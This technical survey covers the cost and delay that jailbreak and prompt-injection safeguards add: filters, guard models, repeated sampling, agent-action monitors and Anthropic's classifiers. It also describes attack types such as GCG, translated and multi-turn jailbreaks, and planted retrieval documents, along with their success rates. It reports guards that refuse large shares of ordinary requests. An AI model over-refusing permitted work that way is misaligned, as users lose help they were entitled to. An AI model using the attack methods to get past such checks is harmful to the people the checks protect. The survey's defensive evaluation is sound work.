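Estimating tail latency also takes more requests than estimating the mean. A test of 100 requests has one observation beyond the 99th percentile, and a test of 1,000 has ten. To measure the delay a safeguard adds, an evaluator can send each request through the system with and without the safeguard and record the difference. This gives a distribution of added delays, including its median and tail. Subtracting one configuration's 95th percentile from the other's does not give the delay added to slow requests, because different requests may be slow in each configuration.

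### Removing noise from timings

In September and October 2022, Narayanan and colleagues measured how much providers' response times vary. They fixed the prompt length and the number of tokens requested, so every repeat should have taken about the same time. For two models from the company AI21, the standard deviation was around 20% of the mean, and for a third it averaged about 55%. Even one of the steadier models had some responses that took three times as long as the others. When they sent more requests at once to an Anthropic model, the running time as much as doubled.

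An evaluator would learn very little from a single run about a safeguard that adds 10%. For a 10% difference to equal two standard errors, each configuration needs about 32 runs if the standard deviation between runs is 20%, and about 240 if it is 55%.

Narayanan and colleagues describe how to calculate the denoised and idealized runtimes that HELM reports. For the denoised runtime, they fit the runtime formula to the fastest of several trials at each prompt and response length, reasoning that interference can only slow a request down. The raw time was longer than this estimate in 96.6% of cases, as expected. Some noise remained, since they estimated that davinci took longer to read 512 tokens (0.045 seconds) than 1,024 tokens (0.033 seconds).

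To measure idealized runtime, they timed models on their own A100 cards instead of through the provider's service. These models had the same architecture as the originals but lacked the trained parameters, which don't affect speed. Davinci took about 0.030 seconds per generated token through OpenAI's service, against 0.081 on the standard set-up. In raw time, it was among the best compromises between speed and accuracy on all four tasks they tested, but in idealized time it was not. They concluded that OpenAI had optimized its service more than other providers had. An evaluator who compares the speed of a commercial moderation service with that of an open guard model on a university server is therefore partly comparing the servers.

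Neither method replaces ordinary timing. Taking the fastest trial discards the queues and slow responses that users experience, and Narayanan and colleagues accept that raw latency is still a good measure of that experience. They left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI had not published the models' architectures.

An evaluator timing a safeguard has to keep the conditions the same for both configurations and report them. On the evaluator's own hardware, these are:

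- the type and number of cards
- the serving software and its version
- the number of requests the software processes together (the batch size)
- the number of requests waiting or in progress

An evaluator who uses a model through a provider can't see most of this, but can still report the provider, the region of its servers, the date and time of day, and the number of repeats. It also helps to alternate between the baseline and the safeguarded system. If all the baseline runs happen at night and all the others at midday, the difference in load will look like an effect of the safeguard. Repeating an identical prompt can also distort the timings, because caching may speed up every run after the first.

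### When tokens and time disagree

Batch size affects what "time per query" means, but it is easy to overlook. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that processes a batch of 100 examples in one second. Its throughput is 100 examples per second and its latency is one second. Dividing one second by 100 gives 10 milliseconds per example, but no result is available that soon.

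GuardReasoner's published times seem to be of this kind. Liu and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter model with a guard trained on the same number of examples but without reasoning. Per query, output rose from 17.09 to 260.26 tokens, about 15-fold, while time rose from 13.87 to 35.77 milliseconds, only 2.6-fold. They call the added time tolerable. They used one H100 card and don't state how many queries it processed at once.

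Generating 260 tokens in 35.77 milliseconds works out to about 7,300 tokens per second, which is too fast for a single query. To generate a token in the ordinary way, the card has to read all 16 GB of the model's parameters from memory. An H100 can read roughly 3.35 TB per second, so each token takes at least 4.8 milliseconds. A single user would wait at least 1.2 seconds for the 260 tokens, about 35 times the published figure. The guard without reasoning would need at least 0.08 seconds for its 17 tokens, also well above its published time. Both published times must describe many queries sharing the card.

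They are still useful for estimating capacity. On this workload, one card could handle about 72 checks per second without reasoning and 28 with it. They also suggest why time rose so much less than tokens. If both guards read prompts of similar length, the two measurements fit a fixed 12.3 milliseconds per query plus 0.09 milliseconds per generated token. The guard without reasoning would then have spent nearly all its time on the fixed part, which includes reading the prompt. But a user who sends a single request when traffic is light would notice an extra second or more, not 22 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues' timings are consistent with this. GuardReasoner was among the slowest guards they tested, while most of the others added no more than half a second.

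Time and tokens can also move in opposite directions. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, studied systems that look up documents and give them to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker can plant false documents in the collection. GuardRAG fetches ten documents instead of the usual five, groups them by similarity of meaning, and removes the group that looks most like a coordinated plant. Jiao and colleagues measured four defences on two RTX 4090 cards:

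| Defence | Tokens per query | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|
| GuardRAG | 407.7 | 7.715 |
| InstructRAG | 1,466.1 | 1.638 |
| RobustRAG | 1,475.8 | 11.983 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 1,978.9 | 11.301 |

GuardRAG used 28% as many tokens as InstructRAG but took 4.7 times as long. InstructRAG and RobustRAG differed by less than 1% in tokens, but their running times differed by a factor of seven.

Several things could cause this. The table adds prompt tokens to generated ones, although generated tokens take far longer. It also doesn't show how many separate calls each defence made. In GuardRAG's case, a different model converts the documents into numbers that represent their meaning, and the token count leaves out that model's work. Jiao and colleagues conclude that their method needs no additional generation by the language model, which is true but doesn't make it quick. They don't break down the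 7.7 seconds or give a time for an undefended system. Some of it may be the ordinary work of searching a large collection, so there is no way to calculate GuardRAG's extra delay from these figures. (InstructRAG's speed came with much weaker protection. With five planted documents, GPT-4o and questions from the HotpotQA dataset, 87% of attacks succeeded against it and 8% against GuardRAG.)

Wang's, Liu's and Jiao's groups all name their graphics cards, but they report their timings as averages. An operator could not work out from these how long the slowest-served 5% of users would wait.

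### Energy and where to draw the boundary

The simplest estimate of energy multiplies time by power. Narayanan and colleagues write it as

$$E = t \times n \times P$$

where $t$ is the idealized runtime, $n$ the number of cards serving the request, and $P$ the power each one draws. For the davinci-sized model and its 100-token response, that is 8.2 seconds on eight cards. If each draws 400 watts, the response uses about 26,000 joules, or 7.3 watt-hours.

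This counts only the chips. The server also has processors, memory, fans and power supplies, and the data centre has cooling and electrical losses. Suppose the rest of the server draws half as much power as the chips, and the building uses 1.2 times as much energy as the computers inside it, a ratio operators call power usage effectiveness. The response then uses 10.9 watt-hours at the server and 13.1 at the data centre, 1.8 times the figure for the chips. If both configurations run on the same equipment and the evaluator scales both figures by the same factors, the percentage overhead doesn't change. Comparing one paper's chip figure with another's data-centre figure, however, would be seriously misleading.

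An evaluator with access to the machine can measure energy more accurately by reading the card's power sensor at short intervals and summing the power over time, since a card often draws less than its rated maximum. For a batch, it makes sense to divide the energy of the whole run by the number of requests. The davinci estimate assigns all eight cards to one request, so it would greatly overstate the energy per request on a busy server.

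Evaluators also need to decide whether to count the energy used while a safeguard is idle. If a guard has its own card that draws 300 watts during a 0.2-second check and 60 watts while waiting, each check uses 60 joules. When requests arrive ten seconds apart, the card uses another 588 joules between checks, nearly ten times as much. Whether to attribute this idle energy to the safeguard depends on whether the card would otherwise be switched off or doing something else.

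Customers of a commercial provider can't read its power sensors, so they rely on estimates or the provider's figures. *Breaking the ICE* bases its energy and carbon estimates on idealized runtime, which assumes standard hardware and software and the minimum number of cards needed. This allows a fair comparison between models but doesn't measure what any particular data centre consumed.

A safeguard's effect on delay can differ greatly from its effect on energy use. A guard that runs in parallel with the main model may add no delay but still use energy on every request. If it blocks a prompt late, the energy the main model has already used is wasted.

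### Why cost measures rank systems differently

Before researchers began timing safeguards, Dehghani and colleagues examined three common indicators of a model's efficiency: its number of parameters, the number of arithmetic operations it performs, and its speed. Researchers often report only one or two, assuming that all three are correlated. Dehghani and colleagues show that the ranking of models can reverse when the indicator changes.

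One example is an image model that splits each picture into square patches and processes each patch somewhat as a language model processes a token. Shrinking the patches from 64 pixels across to 8 lowers the number of parameters by 9%, from 95.3 million to 86.5 million, but it produces many more patches, so the number of operations rises 84-fold and the time per image 65-fold. Judged by parameter count alone, the slowest version would seem the most efficient.

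Operation counts can also be misleading. Dehghani and colleagues compared an image model with many layers to one with fewer but wider layers. The two had similar numbers of parameters and operations, and the deeper model seemed more efficient by both measures. Its advantage was no longer clear when they measured speed, because layers must run in sequence while the work within a wide layer can run in parallel. Memory access and hardware built for particular kinds of calculation also cause gaps between operation counts and speed. Dehghani and colleagues cite a technique that removes 75% of a network's operations but can still make it slower on a GPU, because the GPU handles one large multiplication better than several small ones. *The Framework Tax* (2023) also finds that operation counts often fail to predict real speed.

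The indicators mostly agree within a single family of models, so one indicator may be enough to compare two sizes of the same guard. Safeguards as a group vary much more. One adds a second model, another sends ten copies of the prompt, and a third runs a clustering program. Dehghani and colleagues advise reporting every available indicator and limiting any efficiency claim to the exact set-up tested. For GuardRAG, such a claim would cover language-model tokens on one pair of graphics cards and would have to appear next to the 7.7 seconds.

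## What common safeguards add to cost and delay

A safeguard's overhead depends mainly on the operation it adds to each request. Scoring a prompt with a filter takes a fraction of a second, while generating five more full responses can take over a minute. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues published the most complete figures so far. Several other groups have measured some of the same defences under different conditions.

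### Eleven defences on six models

The six models in the study are DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3, Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2-7B. Their developers released all of them between May and August 2024, so they were about two years old when the paper came out, and they are far smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots. Zhang and colleagues took four kinds of measurement:

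- **Safety.** They sent each system the unsafe prompts from XSTest and had GPT-4o-mini sort the responses into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. The acceptance rate is the share of unsafe prompts that the system failed to reject.
- **Over-refusal.** They used the safe prompts from XSTest, which contain alarming words, and ordinary user requests from a dataset called Open Assistant.
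- **Task accuracy.** They tested school mathematics (GSM8K), instruction following (IFEval), and exam questions in health, law and mathematics (MMLU-Pro). The results cover three of the six models.
- **Cost.** They recorded average input tokens, output tokens, latency and energy per request on Open Assistant, using a server with A6000 graphics cards.

The unsafe prompts are plain dangerous questions, with no jailbreak wrapped around them. A defence that works by breaking up an adversarial string has nothing to break up here, so the safety column undersells it. The partial-refusal rates are also hard to use, because in some rows full and partial refusals add up to more than 100%. The figures below are therefore full refusals. These are the results for Mistral:

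| Defence | Input tokens | Output tokens | Latency (s) | Unsafe prompts accepted | Ordinary requests refused | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 436 | 12.3 | 28.0% | 2.0% | 55% |
| Perplexity filter | 53 | 480 | 13.5 | 27.5% | 43.3% | 55% |
| ICD | 88 | 306 | 8.6 | 35.0% | 3.5% | 54% |
| Self-Reminder | 89 | 328 | 9.2 | 27.8% | 0.4% | 54% |
| PriorityGoal | 850 | 340 | 9.7 | 10.6% | 0.0% | 48% |
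| Intention Analysis | 390 | 352 | 10.3 | 14.0% | 2.8% | 1% |
| Self-Paraphrase | 334 | 637 | 18.0 | 31.2% | 2.0% | 32% |
| Retokenization | 86 | 323 | 9.1 | 25.5% | 29.0% | 32% |
| Llama Guard | 622 | 435 | 12.3 | 25.5% | 2.0% | 55% |
| Self-Exam | 507 | 487 | 13.7 | 25.6% | 3.5% | 55% |
| Self-Defend | 161 | 468 | 13.1 | 1.0% | 67.7% | 1% |
| SmoothLLM | 242 | 2,627 | 74.8 | 27.5% | 3.5% | 44% |

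Latency divided by output tokens is 28 or 29 milliseconds in every row. Input tokens have little effect on latency. PriorityGoal adds about 800 of them and still finishes sooner than the undefended model because its answers are shorter. On this hardware, with short questions and long answers, a defence adds latency only if it makes some model write more.

### A statistical filter

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a prompt of $n$ tokens it is

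$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to token $i$ after reading the ones before it. The odd-looking strings from the GCG attack score very high. A perplexity filter refuses any prompt above a chosen threshold.

Zhang and colleagues recommend simple rule-based defences such as this one as often "the safest default" for general-purpose assistants. The filter didn't change accuracy on GSM8K or MMLU-Pro for any of the three models, and it raised latency by only 8% to 11%. But it fully refused between 42.9% and 44.9% of ordinary Open Assistant requests, compared with 1.6% to 2.8% for the undefended models. Acceptance of unsafe prompts fell by half a percentage point or less on four models, by one point on Qwen2 and by 3.5 points on Phi-3.5. A filter that refuses more than 40% of ordinary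 requests is not a sensible default, however little delay it adds. The accuracy benchmarks didn't reveal this problem, probably because they consist of well-formed exam questions, which are easy for a language model to predict.

Wang and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in their 2025 comparison of guardrails, which used Llama 3 8B (April 2024) and the older Vicuna 13B. Their perplexity filter had the best false-positive score of the 13 guardrail variants they ranked. They set its threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in a standard set of plainly worded harmful requests, so ordinary English would rarely exceed it. But the filter flagged only 38% of GCG attacks on Llama 3 and none of the prompts from the other eight attacks. With this threshold, it might be worth adding as an extra layer against one kind of attack.

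Wang and colleagues calculated perplexity with Llama 2 7B, so the filter used about as much graphics memory as a guard model of the same size.

### Why refusals make a system look cheap

Refusals lower the average token count, just as blocked prompts lower the average delay. If a system refuses a share $q$ of requests, its average cost is

$$\bar{c} = (1-q)\,c_{\text{answer}} + q\,c_{\text{refusal}}$$

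Suppose an answer takes 500 tokens and a refusal takes 20. Raising the refusal rate $q$ from 2% to 40% lowers the average response from 490 tokens to 308. This 37% drop makes the system look more efficient, but each answer still takes 500 tokens and far fewer users get one.

Retokenization shows something close to this in real data. It splits the words of a prompt into smaller tokens than usual, in the hope of disrupting an attack while leaving the text readable to the model. Zhang and colleagues found that it reduced latency on all six models:

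| Model | Change in latency | Ordinary requests refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | −48% | 2.8% | 40.2% |
| Mistral 7B | −26% | 2.0% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | −24% | 1.6% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −9% | 1.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −7% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | −2% | 1.6% | 13.0% |

The models that refused most also saved the most time. Refusals probably don't account for all of the savings, since a model may also write a shorter answer when it can only partly interpret a garbled prompt. With Retokenization, DeepSeek's acceptance of unsafe prompts rose from 18% to 33%.

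The perplexity filter's figures don't follow the pattern. Output tokens rose by 8% to 10% on every model, even though the filter refused more than 40% of requests. The average prompt also grew by about ten tokens, although a filter adds no text to the prompt. Both increases would make sense if the averages excluded blocked requests and those requests were shorter than most. In that case, Mistral's average of 480 output tokens for the 57% of requests that passed the filter would be about 270 per request received, compared with 436 without the filter. The filter could therefore appear to raise output by a tenth or lower it by more than a third, depending on whether the average includes blocked requests.

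An evaluator can avoid this by reporting the average cost of an answered request, the average cost of a refused one, and the share of requests refused. The evaluator also needs separate averages for harmless and harmful requests, because saving compute by refusing a harmless request, such as one for a recipe, is not a benefit.

### Added instructions

Some defences only change the prompt. ICD's examples of safe behaviour and Self-Reminder's note to act responsibly each add roughly 35 to 50 input tokens. PriorityGoal adds 740 to 850 tokens of text telling the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness.

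These additions often made the models faster. ICD lowered latency on all six models, by 1% to 30%. Increased refusals explain little of that drop, at least on Mistral, where latency fell by 30% but full refusals rose by only 1.5 points. The models may have been imitating the short examples. Token counts don't show what the models left out, so they can't establish whether users lost anything.

Time and money can move in different directions here. If a generated token costs six times as much as a prompt token, PriorityGoal's bill on Mistral is about 9% higher than the baseline's, while its latency is 21% lower. (Caching the instructions would recover part of the difference.)

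An operator could not safely assume that a result from Mistral, Llama 3.1 or Qwen2 would hold for the other two, even though all three are small models from the same year. In the Mistral table, PriorityGoal looks like the best of the eleven defences. It cut acceptance of unsafe prompts from 28% to 11%, refused no ordinary requests and saved time, although Mistral's score on the health questions fell from 42% to 16%. On Llama 3.1, it raised acceptance of unsafe prompts from 7.5% to 25.6%. GSM8K accuracy fell from 81% to 8% on Llama 3.1 and from 80% to 2% on Qwen2. Drops that large suggest that the models stopped answering the questions, or answered in a form the scoring program couldn't read, more than that their arithmetic got worse.

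Self-Paraphrase has the model reword the request before answering it, which adds both instructions and a full generation step. Latency rose by between 2% and 47%, and acceptance of unsafe prompts rose on five of the six models. Rewording a plainly harmful question keeps the harmful intent and may remove the words that would have triggered a refusal.

Paraphrasing did much better in a test with real jailbreaks. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built PandaGuard, a framework for testing attacks against defences, and used about 3 billion tokens to test 49 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They counted an attack as successful only if a judge model gave the response the maximum harm score of 10. Paraphrasing was among the strongest of the nine defences they compared, and they describe it as a practical compromise between protection, token use and answer quality. The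 two results are compatible because paraphrasing changes a prompt's exact wording, which a jailbreak depends on and a plain request does not.

### Guard models

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, using Llama Guard to check responses multiplied input tokens by 12 to 19. Across the five models with results, latency changed by between −0.07 and +0.31 seconds, at most 2.4%, and energy use by at most about 4%. These timings don't support the paper's description of Llama Guard and SmoothLLM as the two defences with the largest overhead. The description is fairer for a customer who pays by the token, whose bill on Mistral would rise by about 22% at the same six-to-one price ratio.

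Llama Guard's benefit was also small. Acceptance of unsafe prompts fell by 1 to 4 points on four models and rose by about 2 on the other two.

Wang and colleagues tested more capable guards, and against actual jailbreaks. They ran nine attacks on Llama 3 8B, including GCG, prompts translated into Bengali, and conversations that approach a harmful topic over several turns. The average attack success rates were:

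| Guardrail | Average attack success | Extra delay on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | – |
| GuardReasoner, checking the prompt | 13.5% | among the longest |
| WildGuard, checking the prompt | 14.3% | generally under 0.5 s |
| SelfDefend, judging the user's intent | 15.0% | negligible |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | negligible |
| Llama Guard, checking the prompt | 22.7% | negligible |
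| Perplexity filter | 23.9% | negligible |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | generally under 0.5 s |

GuardReasoner added more delay than WildGuard but beat it by less than one percentage point. Prompt Guard is a classifier with only 86 million parameters and needs almost no memory. It blocked all 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, but let through all the Bengali prompts and 99.5% of the prompts from one of the multi-turn attacks. Its average is respectable partly because Llama 3 refuses most of the Bengali prompts on its own. Prompt Guard also ranked first on Wang and colleagues' composite score of five measures, but that ranking depends on giving memory and delay as much weight as attack success.

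The fast guards differ in how many harmless requests they block. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, one version of SelfDefend flagged 22.1%. WildGuard flagged more than 10% when given only the prompt and less than 5% when also given the response, but waiting for the response adds delay.

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, compared small classifiers, commercial moderation services, and general models that they prompted to act as moderators. The authors work at Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails, and two of the systems they tested are their employer's. One of these, a small classifier called iad-v3, was the fastest on both sets of tests, at about 0.04 seconds per check. The general models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, a line-up from 2024 and early 2025. Kuamr and colleagues gave each one a short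 prompt, a detailed prompt with definitions, and a prompt that asked for four steps of written reasoning before the verdict:

| Moderator | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | Reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.42 s | 0.59 s | 1.86 s |
| GPT-4o | 1.04 s | 1.47 s | 4.82 s |
| Mistral Large | 1.28 s | 1.64 s | 8.69 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.20 s | 4.49 s | 8.59 s |

These are averages over five sets of attacks. The paper's text gives 8.6 seconds for the slowest check, but the highest figure in its tables is 8.86 seconds, more than 200 times as long as the small classifier takes.

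The extra seconds didn't reliably improve the verdicts. Kumar and colleagues score each moderator with F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts it catches with the share of its alarms that are right. Switching from the detailed prompt to the reasoning prompt raised Gemini's score on all five sets of attacks, but lowered GPT-4o's on four of them while more than tripling the time. On one set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the reasoning prompt gave every model its lowest score among the three prompts.

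The small classifier is fast and catches attacks well, but it also blocks a lot of harmless text. On a collection of popular role-play instructions for ChatGPT, its $F_1$ score was 0.619, while GPT-4o with the short prompt scored 0.995. If all the prompts in a set are harmless and a moderator lets through a share $a$ of them, then $F_1 = 2a/(1+a)$. Assuming the collection contains nothing harmful, the classifier blocked about 55% of it and GPT-4o blocked about 1%.

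The delays reported in these studies can't be ranked together. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama Guard adds at most 0.31 seconds on A6000 cards, while Wang and colleagues found a negligible delay on H800s. Kumar and colleagues measured 0.96 seconds on attacks and 1.54 seconds on harmless prompts. The studies differ in hardware, text and possibly the version of Llama Guard. Comparisons within one study, such as the reasoning prompt against the detailed prompt on the same model, are much more reliable.

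### Self-checks

In Self-Exam, a harm filter from Phute and colleagues, the model reviews its own finished response. Zhang and colleagues found that it added between 2% and 12% to latency, depending mainly on the length of the verdict, which averaged 6 extra output tokens on Qwen2 and around 50 on most of the other models. Limiting the verdict to one word would remove most of that overhead. Task accuracy barely changed. Acceptance of unsafe prompts fell by 6 points on Phi-3.5 and by less than 3 on the other models, except Gemma, where it rose slightly. Phute and colleagues reported a much stronger result, a 98% detection rate, but they tested the filter on responses to successful attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested it on answers to plain questions that the model had not refused.

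Self-Defend has a second copy of the model check the prompt. It was the most effective of the eleven defences at blocking unsafe prompts, with acceptance of those prompts at 2% or lower on five models and 8.5% on DeepSeek. Latency stayed within 12% of the baseline. The trade-off looks good on Llama 3.1, where acceptance of unsafe prompts fell from 7.5% to 1.5%, latency rose by 8%, and refusals of ordinary requests rose only from 1.6% to 4.4%. Refusals of the alarming-sounding XSTest prompts rose more, from 4.8% to 17.2%. On Mistral, however, it refused more than two thirds of ordinary requests.

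Mistral's average output rose from 436 tokens to 468 despite all those refusals. Self-Defend's check is meant to run alongside the main model, so the system may have written full answers and then discarded them. In that case, each answer that reached a user would have taken about 1,450 output tokens, more than three times the baseline. Alternatively, the averages may leave out refused requests, as they seem to for the perplexity filter. Separate figures for answered and refused requests would show which explanation is correct.

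The check seems not to have run in parallel. It added 31 tokens and 0.84 seconds, almost exactly the time Mistral needs to write 31 tokens one after another.

### Repeated sampling

SmoothLLM has by far the largest overhead in the study. On Llama 3.1, it raised latency from 12.5 to 75.2 seconds and energy use from about 3,000 to 17,900 joules. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an increase of more than 400%, but the figures in their tables work out to about 500% for both. Input tokens, output tokens, latency and energy all rose roughly sixfold on all six models, as would be expected if SmoothLLM generated six full responses one after another.

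SmoothLLM necessarily uses extra tokens, but the added delay is avoidable. Wang and colleagues list it among the guardrails that generally add no more than half a second, possibly because they processed the altered copies together or allowed shorter responses. Shen and colleagues counted total tokens instead of time and found that SmoothLLM-type defences used up to five times as many as the baseline. The multiple depends mostly on how many copies the evaluator chose to run, so estimates of five and six times the baseline don't conflict.

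Acceptance of plain harmful questions fell only slightly, by 4 points on Qwen2, 3 on Phi-3.5 and less than 2 on the other models. SmoothLLM did better against GCG, reducing the attack's success rate on Llama 3 from 13% to 2% in tests by Wang and colleagues. Averaged over all nine attacks, however, the success rate was higher with SmoothLLM (30.3%) than with no defence (23.7%). One multi-turn attack, whose success rate rose from 22.7% to 89.3%, accounts for the whole difference. Without that attack, the averages are 23.0% with SmoothLLM and 23.8% with no defence. SmoothLLM has the most overhead of the defences compared, and is worth that overhead, if at all, only for an operator who expects attacks like GCG.

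Shen and colleagues also measured how the defences affect ordinary answers, by having a judge compare them with a reference model's. Some defences lowered answer quality by up to 25%. The perplexity filter preserved quality but gave weak protection, much as Wang and colleagues found.

### Checks on an agent's actions

An agent takes many steps per task, and a guardrail may have to check every one. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface. It is meant to catch actions that look harmless at the time but cause trouble later. In the paper's example, an agent changes the computer's main Python installation to get one project running, which breaks other programs that depend on the old version.

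SafePred works as follows:

1. The agent proposes one or more candidate actions.
2. For each candidate, a language model reads the state of the screen, the task, the safety policies, the recent steps and the current plan. It predicts the immediate result and the longer-term effect on the task.
3. The model lists any policies the action would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score.
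4. If at least one candidate scores below the threshold, the agent picks from those and carries on.
5. If none does, the guardrail writes an explanation, the agent revises its plan and proposes new actions, and the check starts again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

With $T$ steps, $k$ candidates per step and at most $C$ attempts per step, a task can trigger up to $T \times k \times C$ checks. For example, a hypothetical task with 20 steps and two candidates per step needs 40 checks if every step passes at the first attempt. At 5,000 tokens per check, the guardrail processes 200,000 tokens. If a quarter of the steps need a second attempt, the task needs 50 checks, plus the agent's work to propose new actions. The agent also waits for a prediction at every step, so the delay adds up over the task.

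Chen and colleagues report safety above 97.6% on two benchmarks, and up to 21.4% better task performance than guardrails that judge only the current action. Better task performance can offset some of the overhead, because an agent that avoids a mistake needs no extra steps to repair it. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter version on 1,500 examples from larger models and found its safety comparable to that of DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model. Using the smaller version lowers the cost of each check but not the number of checks.

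*Token-Flow Firewall* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenWall, a system designed to avoid using a large model for most checks. It protects agents that keep memories and files between sessions. TokenWall checks text before it does something consequential, such as enter the agent's memory, run as a command or leave the machine. Simple rules catch the obvious violations first. A small local model, Qwen3-4B, then examines what remains, and only doubtful or high-impact cases go to a larger remote model. The system can allow the text, rewrite it, block it or ask a human.

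They ran 88 attack cases on an agent powered by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model. ClawKeeper had the lowest attack success of the existing defences:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Refused | Sent to a human | Time per attack case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGuardrails | 45.5% | 54.5% | 0.0% | 0.67 s |
| ClawKeeper | 14.7% | 15.9% | 69.3% | 64.3 s |
| TokenWall | 12.5% | 54.5% | 33.0% | 16.9 s |

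TokenWall took about a quarter of ClawKeeper's time. The two differed in attack success by about two cases out of 88, too few to show that TokenWall is safer. TokenWall was 25 times slower than OpenGuardrails but let through far fewer attacks, so whether it counts as fast or slow depends on the baseline.

The kind of traffic matters even more. TokenWall added only 0.69 seconds to each harmless case, presumably because few of them reach the larger model. An average over a realistic mix would be much closer to 0.69 seconds than to 16.9.

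### Human review as a resource

In each row of the TokenWall comparison, the first three percentages add up to 100, apart from rounding, because every attack either succeeds, is refused or goes to a human. Compared with ClawKeeper, TokenWall mostly replaced human decisions with automatic refusals. Escalations fell from 69.3% to 33.0%, and refusals rose from 15.9% to 54.5%. This benefits the reviewer, and also the user as long as the refusals are correct.

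Computing time doesn't include the time people spend reviewing escalated cases. If each review takes one minute, ClawKeeper's escalations use about 42 seconds of human attention per attack case on average, and TokenWall's use about 20. Human time generally costs far more than computing time, so for many operators the reduction in review time would be the larger saving. The agent may also sit idle for hours if nobody is there to answer.

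The attack success rates also depend on the reviewers, because an escalated attack counts as stopped. If reviewers approved one in ten escalated attacks, the success rate would rise to 15.8% for TokenWall and 21.6% for ClawKeeper. Mistakes by tired or hurried reviewers weaken a defence more when it relies heavily on human judgement.

Most of an operator's review work would come from harmless actions, because there are so many more of them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that 37 of 38 harmless cases (97.4%) went ahead without human confirmation. At that rate, an agent service with 10,000 harmless actions a day would interrupt about 260 of them. But 38 cases is a very small sample, and the result is statistically compatible with a true interruption rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 14%, or roughly 10 to 1,400 interruptions a day. Before hiring reviewers, an operator would want a test with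 thousands of harmless cases, along with the average time per review and how often reviewers decide wrongly.

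## How Anthropic made its jailbreak classifiers cheaper

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published robustness, refusal and compute figures for two generations of the same safeguard, one from 2025 and one from 2026. The second is largely an attempt to reduce the compute that the first required, so comparing them shows where a guard model's overhead comes from and how a developer can remove most of it.

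### The 2025 system

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution", a list of rules for what a model may and may not say about chemical weapons. They used language models to generate training examples from these rules, then trained two guard models on the examples. The input classifier checks the user's prompt. The output classifier rescores the response after every token, so the operator can stream the text and cut it off partway through.

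Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports how the classifiers affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. Compute cost rose by 23.7%.

The paper's main human test used a prototype, not the system these figures describe. The prototype had much larger classifiers and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. In the test, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning a prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. None of them found one. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demo, probably of the version with smaller classifiers, and 339 participants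 produced one universal jailbreak over roughly 3,700 hours.

### Where the 23.7% comes from

The 23.7% is an estimate from token prices, with no hardware measurement behind it. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chatbot. The average prompt was $N$ = 19,323 tokens long, presumably because it included earlier conversation and documents, and the average response was $M$ = 607 tokens. The input classifier reads the prompt and the output classifier reads the response, and between them they generate only a single token. The overhead is therefore approximately

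$$\frac{(N + M)\,c}{N p + M q}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the main model's prices for prompt and generated tokens, and $c$ is the classifier's price for prompt tokens. Anthropic's list prices at the time were $3 and $15 per million tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $0.80 per million prompt tokens for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smaller model behind the classifiers. These prices give 23.8%, close enough to suggest that this is how the figure arose.

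The overhead given by the formula also depends on the traffic. For the short questions and long answers in the previous section's Mistral tests (41 prompt tokens and 436 generated), the same classifiers at the same prices would add about 6%. Classifier size matters even more. The prototype's classifiers were as large as the model they guarded, so by this formula they would have added about 89%.

Responses make up 3% of the text the two classifiers read, so the output classifier adds very little compute if both are the same size. On a sample of prompts from the human test, the prototype's input classifier reduced the attack success rate from about 14% to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%.

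Prices are an imperfect guide to compute, and Sharma and colleagues made some favourable assumptions in their estimate. They assumed that the provider caches the classifiers' instructions and that the output classifier reads each response once, at the end, although the real system checks it continuously. The estimate doesn't cover delay.

### One classifier for the whole exchange

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that some attacks succeeded because each classifier saw only one side of the conversation. They replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then the response as the model writes it. This cut the rate of serious vulnerabilities in human tests by about half, but used 50% more compute than their version of the older design.

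They attribute the extra compute to the output check. Their version of the older design used a small model for this check, while the exchange classifier uses a Haiku-sized model for everything. The 2025 formula can't account for such a large increase, because if responses are 3% of the text, using a larger model for them could add at most about 3%. Checking a response in small batches while the main model is writing it may take much more compute per token than processing it once. Whatever the reason, the compute figures in the two papers were probably calculated differently.

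### Escalating only suspicious exchanges

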